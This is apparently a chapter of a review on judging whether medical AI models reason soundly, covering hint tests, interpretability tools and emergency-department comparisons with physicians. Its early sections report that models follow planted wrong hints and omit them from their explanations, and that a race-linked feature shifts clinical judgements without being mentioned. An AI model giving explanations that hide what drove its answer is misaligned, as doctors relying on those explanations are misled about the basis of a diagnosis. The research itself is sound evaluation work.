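A hint test checks whether a model's explanation leaves out something the evaluator knows influenced the answer. The evaluator asks a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue must have caused the switch, barring random variation, so a complete explanation should mention it.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to questions. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51 of the 100 cases, and the researchers detected no mentions of it by the other two models. When the hint was right, all three models followed it almost every time, and even Claude never mentioned it.

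Claude chose the hinted answer in about 80% of cases, whether or not it mentioned the hint. Mentioning the hint is still useful, because a doctor who sees that the diagnosis came from a hint knows to ignore the clinical argument that follows.

In an exam prompt, a model might also reasonably follow a line that claims to give the correct answer, because the line could have come from the examiner. A more realistic cue for the man with urethritis would be a referral letter suggesting syphilis, which a doctor should consider but not simply accept.

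The missing mentions should also be interpreted with caution. The prompt asked for an explanation of two to four sentences, and the automatic detector looked for phrases containing the word "hint", so it would have missed "the prompt states that B is correct". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason at length before they reply, but the researchers tested only the short explanation in the reply. This fairly tests what a clinician would see, though the hidden reasoning may have mentioned the hint.

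Failing to mention a cue counts against an explanation only if the cue affected the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 picked up a pattern in the position of the correct options, lost up to 36% in accuracy and never mentioned the pattern. Afolabi and colleagues tested a similar pattern by giving models three worked examples whose answer was always B. The models' explanations didn't mention this pattern either, but that doesn't count against them because the pattern had almost no effect. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

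*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger medical test with 1,804 questions and seven kinds of misleading cue, including false appeals to clinical guidelines, a user's suggestion, a highlighted option and a reference to the model's previous answer. The paper reports a trade-off between accuracy and safety in all seven models tested, which included GPT-4o, o4-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1 72B. The safety measure combines whether a model resists the cue and whether it mentions it. QwQ 32B came closest to balancing accuracy and safety.

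The printed formula for faithfulness makes this result hard to interpret. It divides the number of prompts on which a model both follows the cue and mentions it by the total number of prompts. Suppose one model follows 100 of 1,000 cues and mentions 90 of those, and another follows 600 and mentions 300. The first scores 9% and the second 30%, although the first mentioned a much larger share of the cues it followed. Dividing by the number of cues followed would give 90% and 50%. If the researchers calculated the score as printed, no model can score well on both resisting cues and faithfulness, which limits the safety score and could produce some of the trade-off.

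### How the classifier changes the result

The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning chains from 12 open models. The questions were mostly non-medical, and in every case the model had switched to a wrong answer that a hint suggested. A search for 38 text patterns rated 74.4% of the chains as faithful. Adding a panel of three judge models for the chains that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each chain treated the hint as a reason for the answer, rated 69.7% as faithful.

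The gap was largest when the hint was another person's opinion. The combined search and panel rated 97.3% of those chains as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated 53.9% as faithful. In 883 cases the panel accepted a chain that Claude rejected, and the reverse happened twice. Most of the disagreement was over chains that mentioned the opinion without clearly presenting it as a reason. A chain might begin "The referring doctor suspects syphilis" and then argue for syphilis entirely from the symptoms. A lenient classifier would accept that chain as faithful, but a clinician could easily conclude that the diagnosis was based on the symptoms.

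The choice of classifier also changed which model looked best. Qwen3.5 27B ranked first with the combined method and seventh with Claude as the classifier. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8% respectively, while earlier studies that used other questions, hints and classifiers reported 39% and 59%. A single faithfulness percentage for a model is close to meaningless without the exact hint, the grading rule and a sample of the reasoning chains. Evaluators should use at least two grading rules and have clinicians read the chains where the rules give different results.

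### Whether a chain can leave out the hint and still be faithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test itself. They argue that any written explanation must compress what happened inside the model, so a chain of thought can omit the hint and still describe part of the real reasoning. They would call such a chain incomplete rather than unfaithful.

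Their best evidence comes from causal mediation, which splits the effect of a hint into a direct part and a part that passes through the chain. Suppose a model gives syphilis a probability of 5% for the man with urethritis. The evaluator adds a doctor's opinion in favour of syphilis and saves the new chain, which argues for syphilis without mentioning the doctor. Two further runs separate the effects:

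- Keep the original chain and add the doctor's opinion. If the probability of syphilis rises to 20%, the direct effect is 15 points.
- Remove the doctor's opinion and use the new chain. If the probability rises to 45%, the effect through the chain is 40 points.

These numbers are invented. In the actual experiments, which used general-knowledge and science questions, chains that didn't mention the hint still shifted the answer towards it. The main tests used three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and several tests of two larger models showed similar effects. This is good evidence that the chains helped produce the answer, and it counts against the idea that they only justified an answer the model had already reached.

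Their argument that the model was using the hint throughout, and only sometimes wrote it down, is weaker. They sampled many chains for each question and calculated how often at least one would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this rose steadily to nearly 90% with 16 chains. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of chains would also mention it at least once in 16 chains about 89% of the time. A clinician normally reads one explanation, which would have a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. With the other two kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference for the small models.

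The judge model in this study was also unreliable. It detected only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint, so some chains it labeled as not mentioning the hint did mention it. The researchers repeated two of their other tests using only chains with no hint-related words and reached the same conclusions.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and they don't expect a chain to include everything. In Barez and colleagues' terms, Zaman and Srivastava have shown that some chains meet the conditions of relevance and dependence but fail completeness. That failure can matter a great deal in medicine. If a model diagnoses syphilis because a colleague suggested it, but its explanation cites only the symptoms, a doctor may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

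### What a clinician can use a rationale for

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. Barez and colleagues discuss the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from a similar training case and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation misrepresents how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor can use it to check the diagnosis against the evidence. For the man with urethritis, the doctor can confirm that the culture was empty, that chlamydia doesn't grow on ordinary plates, and that these two facts support the conclusion.

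Reading the rationale can also expose mistakes that the answer alone doesn't show. If the question is about chronic mountain sickness and the rationale discusses the acute form, that is a clear warning that the model may have misread the case. The answer may still be right, since models sometimes reach the correct result despite an error in the rationale. A rationale without visible errors is less informative, because a model can write one to justify an answer it remembered or took from a misleading hint.

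A clinician can't safely assume that a factor had no influence just because the rationale doesn't mention it. Someone who suspects that a colleague's opinion swayed the model can delete the opinion and run the case again several times, which gives better evidence than asking the model. One good rationale also doesn't show that the model will use the same findings in the next patient. Trials are needed to find out whether doctors check explanations this carefully or simply trust an answer more because it comes with one.

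People also misreport their reasons, as the psychology students did when a familiar name or age influenced their diagnoses. Barez and colleagues still expect more of a model than of a doctor, because people can check a doctor's account against records and qualifications, while users often accept a model's chain without any such check. Researchers can also examine and alter a model's internal activity, which they can't do with a doctor making a diagnosis.

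## Looking inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, and the next layer uses these lists to calculate new ones. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, each with 3,584 numbers per token. The model uses the final layer's output to pick its next word. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these numbers, or change some of them partway through and see whether the answer changes.

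Researchers mainly use four tools for this.

| Tool | What it measures | Example in the urethritis case |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether a simple classifier can read a piece of information from the activations | Do the activations reveal that the culture was empty? |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which of many separate features are active at each word | Does a feature for sexually transmitted infection become active at "unprotected sex"? |
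| Activation patching | Whether the answer changes when an activation from another prompt replaces the original one | Does an activation from the *E. coli* version change the answer to urinary infection? |
| Attribution graph | Which features contribute to which others on the way to the answer | Do features for white cells and an empty culture activate one for chlamydia? |

Probes and sparse autoencoders only read the model's activations, while patching changes them. An attribution graph only estimates how features affect one another, so researchers have to check it by changing the features.

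### Readable information may not affect the answer

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces probes to the methods neuroscientists use to decode brain scans. To build a probe, researchers record a model's activations on many labelled cases, train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on new cases.

The usual score for a probe is ROC-AUC, which Zech and colleagues also used for their X-ray networks. For a probe that detects emergencies, it is the chance of ranking a random emergency above a random non-emergency. The probe is a separate classifier that researchers trained on the right answers, so a high score means that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. In the urethritis vignette, a probe could probably detect that the man's mother has rheumatoid arthritis, even if that fact has no effect on the diagnosis.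 To find out whether a piece of information affects the answer, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five open models whether chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered "no" every time, on 432 X-rays labelled with the condition and 432 without it. A probe could still recover some information about the collapsed lungs from both models' activations. Kale and Bajwa attribute the failure partly to a weak internal signal and partly to the models not using it.

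A model that always answers "no" may also have a badly placed cut-off. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 4% for collapsed lungs and 1% for healthy ones. It will never answer "yes", but moving the cut-off from 50% to 2% would fix every error. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where the probability of "yes" carries no information about the diagnosis and only a probe can recover that information. Before concluding that the model has hidden knowledge, an evaluator should therefore check how reliably it gives sick patients a higher probability of "yes" than healthy ones.

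### What a feature represents

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of features, only a few of which should be active at a time. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the text that activates it. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained sparse autoencoders on about 195,000 medical questions and found features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. They also cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can find substantially different features if they start from different random numbers, which means a feature is partly a product of the autoencoder.

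A feature's name can also mislead. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature in a small Gemma 2 model that a public database had labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes it became active when patients had heart valves replaced.

They also looked for features that predicted whether a patient was Black or white. The most predictive one activated on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. They then increased this feature's activation while two Gemma 2 models read 500 hospital summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing the activation of a feature for white patients changed the share by at most 9 points. The prompt made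 the models state the patient's race first, but none of the explanations that followed mentioned race.

This is good evidence that the feature can influence a clinical judgement without appearing in the written reasoning. It is weaker evidence about race itself, because the same feature responds to violence and drug use, and raising it may have added those ideas directly. Ahsan and Wallace also chose the strength of the change partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so the effect is probably much larger than the effect of mentioning a patient's race in a note.

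Removing the feature helped in a simple task. When the smaller model wrote vignettes about cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. The share fell to 46% without the feature and to 64% when the researchers instead told the model to avoid stereotypes. Removing the feature was less successful on more realistic clinical tasks.

### Where the answer format takes effect

In May 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used probes and sparse autoencoders to investigate why small models gave different triage advice when they had to answer with a letter. The format might change how a model represents the patient, or only how it turns that representation into an answer. The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B the same 60 cases with and without the letter requirement. They then used probes to try to separate the 28 cases for which emergency care was an acceptable answer from the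 other 32.

| ROC-AUC of the probe | Case text, letter | Case text, free text | Just before the answer, letter | Just before the answer, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The probes could detect urgency from the case text almost perfectly in both formats. But the results could hardly have differed between formats, because these models process text from left to right. The instruction to choose a letter came after the case, so it couldn't affect the activations already calculated for the case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees some of the similarity.

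The probe read urgency less accurately just before the answer, but the drop was about the same for free-text and letter answers, so it doesn't explain why the two formats led to different advice. Qwen3 8B chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases, even though the probe was close to chance at that point. The model must have been using information that the probe missed, perhaps by attending to the case text again in its last few layers. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

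The study's other evidence is more specific to the letter format. The researchers identified three medical features in each layer they analysed. These were active in the case text but inactive when the model chose its letter. In the two Gemma models, features that were most active on the multiple-choice instructions accounted for more than 91% of the estimated direct effect on the letter.

The researchers used only three features, which they had picked to separate medical from non-medical text rather than urgent from routine cases. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce about 14% of the activations in the Gemma models and 34% in Qwen3, so relevant features could be missing. A different tool, which describes activations in words, showed that Gemma 3 12B still represented the clinical content when it chose a letter, but as a secondary subject.

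Changing the model has not yet confirmed the explanation. When the researchers removed or adjusted features linked to the format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed. They plan to try activation patching next. A test that needed no access to the activations was more informative. Shuffling which letter stood for which level of care raised the model's accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its 71.7% in free text. Most of the model's difficulty with letters seems to have come from how the letters were originally paired with care levels.

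### Changing a patient's gender inside the model

Activation patching uses two similar prompts and three runs. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. A model completes the first with "Paris" and the second with "Rome". The researcher records the activations from the first prompt, runs the second normally, then runs the second again with one activation copied from the first. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

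In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used patching to find where a model represents a patient's gender. They studied OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. When asked for vignettes of multiple sclerosis patients, it made 94% of the patients women. They took the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied it into the vignette prompt, one layer at a time. Patching around layer 18, in the middle of the model, had the most effect. Copying the activation at its normal strength didn't change the patients' gender, but doubling it made all of them men.

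Race was spread across more layers than gender, with an early layer and several middle ones affecting it. Patching one layer worked less well than it had for gender, but patching several neighbouring layers together was more effective.

To test clinical predictions, the researchers then removed gendered words from 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and used patching to make the model represent each patient as male or female. It classified the "female" patients as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often than the "male" ones. When they assigned race in a similar way, it classified "Black" patients as at risk 8.25 points more often than "white" ones. These differences are averages over four wordings of the question, and the results varied considerably between wordings.

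The patch changed only the patient's gender or race, so the result is good evidence that these details can affect the model's prediction. For gender, it is less clear whether the effect is an error, because doctors diagnose depression more often in women. A simpler test, stating the gender in the prompt, showed much the same gender effect, with a gap of 3.6 points. Patching adds information about where in the model the effect arises.

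Patching also slightly changed how high the model ranked the correct diagnosis. The average difference was 0.24 places between male and female patients and 0.08 between Black and white patients. Each comparison used 500 lists of possible diagnoses for a single case, so it provides little evidence about other patients.

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites advice to treat patching results as evidence of a causal contribution in one particular setup, not as a complete account of how the model works. Even when the result is clear, the model might reach the same answer through a different mechanism on another pair of prompts.

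### The gap between what a model encodes and what it answers

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is easy to make a model give the right answer when its activations contain it. The test used 400 patient messages and notes, of which 144 described a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%. A probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers subtract the first figure from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

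That number is misleading because it comes from comparing two different measures. AUC describes how well the probe ranks the cases, whereas the 45.1% also depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. The probe's accuracy was 96% and the model's was 70%, a gap of 26 points. The original scoring also missed many valid warnings because it searched for a fixed list of phrases. Scoring with a better list raised the share of hazards the model recognised to 72.9%, which reduces the researchers' own figure from 53 points to 25.

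The probe may also have relied on a shortcut. Physicians wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those were hazards. The other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 6% of those were hazards. A probe that only recognised which cases physicians had written would score an AUC of about 0.83 and be right 80% of the time, better than the model. An X-ray network that recognises the hospital has the same problem. The probe already scored 0.96 on the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so it probably relied heavily on word choice.

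The attempts to correct the models are informative despite these problems. Basu and colleagues tried one method on Steerling-8B, a model built to work through 33,732 named medical concepts, and three on Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Change inside the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: switch off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
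| Qwen: raise hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |

In Steerling-8B, random concepts did about as well as hazard concepts. The best hazard setting switched the hazard concepts off, which makes little sense if the model was using them to detect danger.

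The sparse autoencoder had no effect on Qwen. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But they trained the autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, compared with about 49 million for O'Neill and colleagues, so it may not have found useful features.

The last two methods both add the average difference between the model's activations on the hazards it detected and those it missed, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. At low strength, they did no better than a random change. At high strength they helped, but corrected at most 24% of the missed hazards. The researchers calculated the difference from the same cases they tested it on, which should have made success more likely. The comparison covers only hazards, so it doesn't show how often the methods would cause false alarms on harmless messages.

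Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found a similar gap on medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered some questions correctly in most runs but got them wrong in others after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, slightly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 ways of adjusting the activations improved the model's answers.

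An evaluator can still use a probe to flag likely errors, even when it doesn't show how to fix the model. Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was right, so that the model could decline to answer when it was probably wrong. On new questions, the probe's AUC was 0.61, better than five other estimates based on a single run but not good enough for a clinic to rely on. Asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points and required no access to the model's activations.

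### Tracing a diagnosis step by step

The most detailed internal evidence of diagnostic reasoning comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. They trained a replacement model with 30 million features to imitate part of Claude's calculations. They then made an attribution graph by estimating how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Because the replacement model is approximate, they tested the main steps by suppressing features in Claude itself.

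In one prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain under her right ribs, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. When asked which one other symptom to check for, Claude suggested visual disturbances. The suggestion is sensible because the findings suggest pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that can affect eyesight.

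The prompt never mentions pre-eclampsia, but features for it became active. Pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for its other signs, including visual problems and protein in the urine. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disease.

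This is strong evidence that Claude used an intermediate concept of the disease in this case. If it had only matched the wording of the prompt to a familiar reply, suppressing pre-eclampsia shouldn't have produced a sensible question about the alternative diagnosis. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a graph can justify "local" trust, meaning trust in this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

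A single textbook prompt may not support even that conclusion. The steps also aren't mechanistic clinical reasoning, because they go from findings to a disease and from the disease to another symptom without working out how the disease would cause either. A doctor who recalled an illness script for pre-eclampsia would follow the same path. The graph is evidence against a crude shortcut, but it can't show whether the model used a sound clinical association or causal inference.

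Lindsey and colleagues also describe a less clear case. A 45-year-old man has had worsening fatigue and breathlessness for a month, and his ankles swell by the evening. Claude suggested asking about chest pain and gave a reasonable explanation. Features for heart failure received input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness, as they should. Features for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart also pushed Claude towards asking about chest pain, but they received only weak input from the man's symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude was comparing the two diagnoses. They also write that the model seems to use many rules of thumb at once, some more medically sound than others.

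The researchers found attribution graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The researchers warn that the medical example doesn't justify trusting a model's answers without expert involvement.

### Disease categories in eleven open models

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, October 2026) used records from many more patients but looked for much broader concepts. It tested 11 open Qwen and Gemma models on up to 8,617 hospital discharge summaries. The researchers used each patient's main billing code to assign the summary to one of 17 chapters of disease, such as circulatory or respiratory. They then looked for a direction in the activations that matched each chapter. A direction is a pattern of numbers that researchers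 can add to the activations or subtract from them.

The models represented these categories at nearly every depth. At the best layer, a single feature could identify a chapter with an average AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. The features were mostly inactive on summaries from a neighbouring chapter, so they weren't just responding to medical text in general.

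Adding a direction to the activations had much more effect at some depths than at others. In Qwen3-8B-Base, it changed the probability of the correct chapter by up to 28 percentage points at some depths, but by only about 2 points at others where the chapter was just as easy to read. This is some of the clearest evidence that a concept can be readable at a layer even when changing it there has little effect on the answer.

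Even at the best settings, the average improvement was small. Adding the correct chapter's direction raised the probability of the right answer by 4 to 8 points in the Qwen models and by 0.1 to 1.9 points in the Gemma models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all 11 models use these concepts, but the effect is compatible with zero for two of the Gemma models, and in two it was no larger than the effect of a random change. Adding the correct direction also gives the model part of the answer, so an improvement shows that the direction can influence the model but doesn't show that the model would have found the right category by itself.

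A chapter is also much too broad to identify a diagnosis. Three of the four options in the urethritis vignette (chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis) belong to the chapter on infectious diseases, so a model could represent that chapter perfectly and still choose the wrong infection.

The researchers also tested whether clinicians preferred answers in which the relevant concept was more active. An orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared pairs of Qwen3.5-27B's answers to questions about bones, joints and muscles. They preferred the answer in which the concept was more active 56% of the time overall, which could easily be chance, and 76% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity. The second result may have another explanation, because an answer that stayed on the subject of bones and joints might both activate the concept and please the raters.

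### What internal evidence can establish

Internal tests are better at finding bad influences on a model's predictions than at showing that the model reasons well. If raising a feature for the patient's race changes a prediction that race shouldn't affect, the evaluator has found a problem, whatever else the model does. The feature in MedGemma that responded to the tone of a question about an X-ray is also a problem. Failing to find such a feature is weak evidence that none exists, because the tools miss part of the activations and researchers can only test the features they think to look for.

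The evidence for sound reasoning so far is that some models form intermediate clinical concepts, which can affect the answer in particular cases. This makes it less plausible that every correct diagnosis is memorised. But a model could form a concept of chlamydia and still choose the answer because it had memorised the question. To investigate this, an evaluator could trace how the model answers the vignette in its published wording and in a new version, then suppress the same clinical features in both. If the model still gave the same answer only for the published wording, it could probably also reach that answer through memory.

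An evaluator should also have clinicians decide in advance which findings ought to contribute to the diagnosis and roughly how much. Otherwise it is too easy to pick a path that resembles good medicine out of a complicated graph. The test should include cases the model got wrong and, as a control, random changes of the same size.

### Who can run these tests

Anyone with the skills and computing power can run these tests on an open model, and free tools make it easier to produce attribution graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Circuit-tracer, an open-source program that calculates them, and Neuronpedia, a website that displays them for selected models.

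Customers of commercial models can usually send prompts and receive answers but can't see the activations, so only the developer, or an auditor it gives access to, can run the tests. Lindsey and colleagues could examine Claude because they worked at Anthropic. Ahsan and colleagues began with biases that other researchers had reported in GPT-4 but had to study OLMo instead.

Results from an open model don't necessarily apply to a closed one, or even to another model built from the same base. Lingshu 7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B are medical versions of the same Qwen model, yet Lingshu detected 67% of the collapsed lungs and HuatuoGPT-Vision detected none. A hospital considering a closed model should ask the developer for internal tests of the exact version it would use, including cases where the tools gave no clear result. If the developer won't provide them, an outside evaluator has to rely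 on how the model behaves.

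## What results on real cases and in trials add

A hospital that can't look inside a model could instead ask whether patients do better when doctors use it. If they do, it may not matter whether the model reasons about disease or follows a shortcut.

### Whether a proven benefit is enough

Some bioethicists argue that measured benefit should settle the matter. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons once removed as much tissue as they could to stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory behind this was wrong. A doctor's own judgement is hard to inspect too. On this view, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because its workings are easier to follow puts patients at risk. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley,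 Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against this charge, while some opponents call the preference for such systems a "lethal prejudice".

The opposing view is that the basis of an answer matters because it predicts how a model will perform on unfamiliar patients. The comparison with drugs is weakest on this point. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital and acts on broadly similar bodies, so a trial in one city is decent evidence about its effects in another. But a model's shortcut may stop working at the next hospital, as happened when Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia network in Indiana.

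The two views are closer in practice than they sound. People who would accept an opaque model on its results usually want results on the exact task, from several populations and compared with current care, so a high exam score wouldn't satisfy them. The two sides then disagree about how much such evidence exists and which failures it would miss.

### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues made one of the best comparisons of a model with doctors on real patients in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026). They tested o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in December 2024, on 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. (Most of the paper's other experiments used o1-preview, a slightly earlier version.) The model and two attending physicians each read the written record at three points in each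 patient's stay and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
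| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 9 more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. By admission, the gaps were 2 and 9 patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

This design removes two of the shortcuts that exam questions allow. The model is very unlikely to have seen these patients' private records in training, and it had no answer options to exploit. But the records themselves could give away the answer. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), a preprint by the same researchers, lists what the model read. At triage, this included the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. At admission, it included the admitting doctors' own assessment and plan, so a model could do well at that stage by repeating what those doctors had written.

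The two physicians read the same text as the model, so the comparison was fair, but the percentages don't show how well either side would do without a colleague's opinion to read. An evaluator could test this by deleting the presumptive diagnosis from the triage record, or replacing it with a plausible wrong one, and rerunning the model. Claude Opus 4.6's response to a friend's opinion about diabetic ketoacidosis suggests this is worth checking.

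In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that even at triage, the model received structured notes rather than the account of a patient who doesn't know which details matter. They write that physicians prepared these notes, whereas the preprint attributes the triage data to nurses, but the objection holds either way. Ranji notes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that clinicians learn to turn a patient's story into a standard format, and models do best when they receive that format. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians "clean up" the cases in many medical benchmarks, including several of their own, and that this may overstate how well models would do with messier data.

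The study also included only patients whom the hospital admitted, so it can't show whether o1 would have caught a serious illness in someone the department sent home. Both comparison physicians were internists rather than emergency specialists, and two people are too few to represent either group. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the paper doesn't analyse which patients the model fails. A shortcut would tend to concentrate errors among groups such as older people or those with unusual symptoms, and the overall percentage can't show whether that happened.

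### Whether the scoring rewards long lists

A physician who writes as allenlimd argues, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, that much of o1-preview's advantage in the *Science* paper comes from listing more possible diagnoses. On 101 published case conferences, the model's first diagnosis was right 66.3% of the time, and its first ten included the right one 81.2% of the time. The scoring didn't limit list length or penalize wrong entries.

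The effect is probably larger in the test of treatment decisions, which produced the paper's most quoted result. On five cases, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary resources. In the example allenlimd examines, one question offers 19 points across 22 items for investigating weight loss and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests. A doctor who orders the four tests that matter most would score far below a model that orders everything.

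This criticism applies less to the emergency patients, because the researchers capped every list at five diagnoses, but a physician who writes down two still has fewer chances to be right than a model that always gives five. The letter also says o1 put the right diagnosis first in 67.1% of triage cases, but that figure counts lists that had it, or something very close, anywhere among the five.

On six unpublished cases, o1-preview didn't score significantly higher than physicians. Its estimated advantage over physicians with ordinary resources was 20 points, but the data were compatible with anything from no difference to about 41 points. In the letter, allenlimd takes the result as a sign that the advantage is small or absent when a test measures focused judgement, but six cases are too few to show that it disappears.

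Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, used much stricter scoring and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from a medical manual's website, revealing each case in stages. According to Mass General Brigham, where many of the researchers work, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. For differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain the findings so far), failure rates often exceeded 80%.

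Those failures include many answers that were mostly right. The model had to select every option that applied, and an answer counted as a failure if it missed any correct option or included any wrong one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model gets each one right 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time and fail the other 80%. The same answers would score 85% if each option counted separately.

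Strict scoring doesn't explain the whole gap. The paper also reports average accuracy, which was between 81% and 90% for every model and so seems to give partial credit. By this measure, the models still scored about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. Doctors would probably also do worse early in a case, when they have less information, but Rao and colleagues didn't test any. They also left optional reasoning settings off.

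They conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, but their failure rate can't establish this because it counts opposite mistakes the same way. A model fails if it lists one disease and ignores the rest, and it also fails if it lists every correct disease plus one extra. The Boston scoring would have given the second model full marks. To separate the two mistakes, an evaluator should report how many of the right diagnoses a model listed and how many wrong ones it added.

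### Information the model didn't ask for

The vignette of the man with urethritis mentions unprotected sex on a recent trip. A real patient might say only that it burns when he urinates, and the doctor would have to ask about the rest. Whoever writes a vignette has already chosen which facts to include, and choosing them is a large part of diagnosis.

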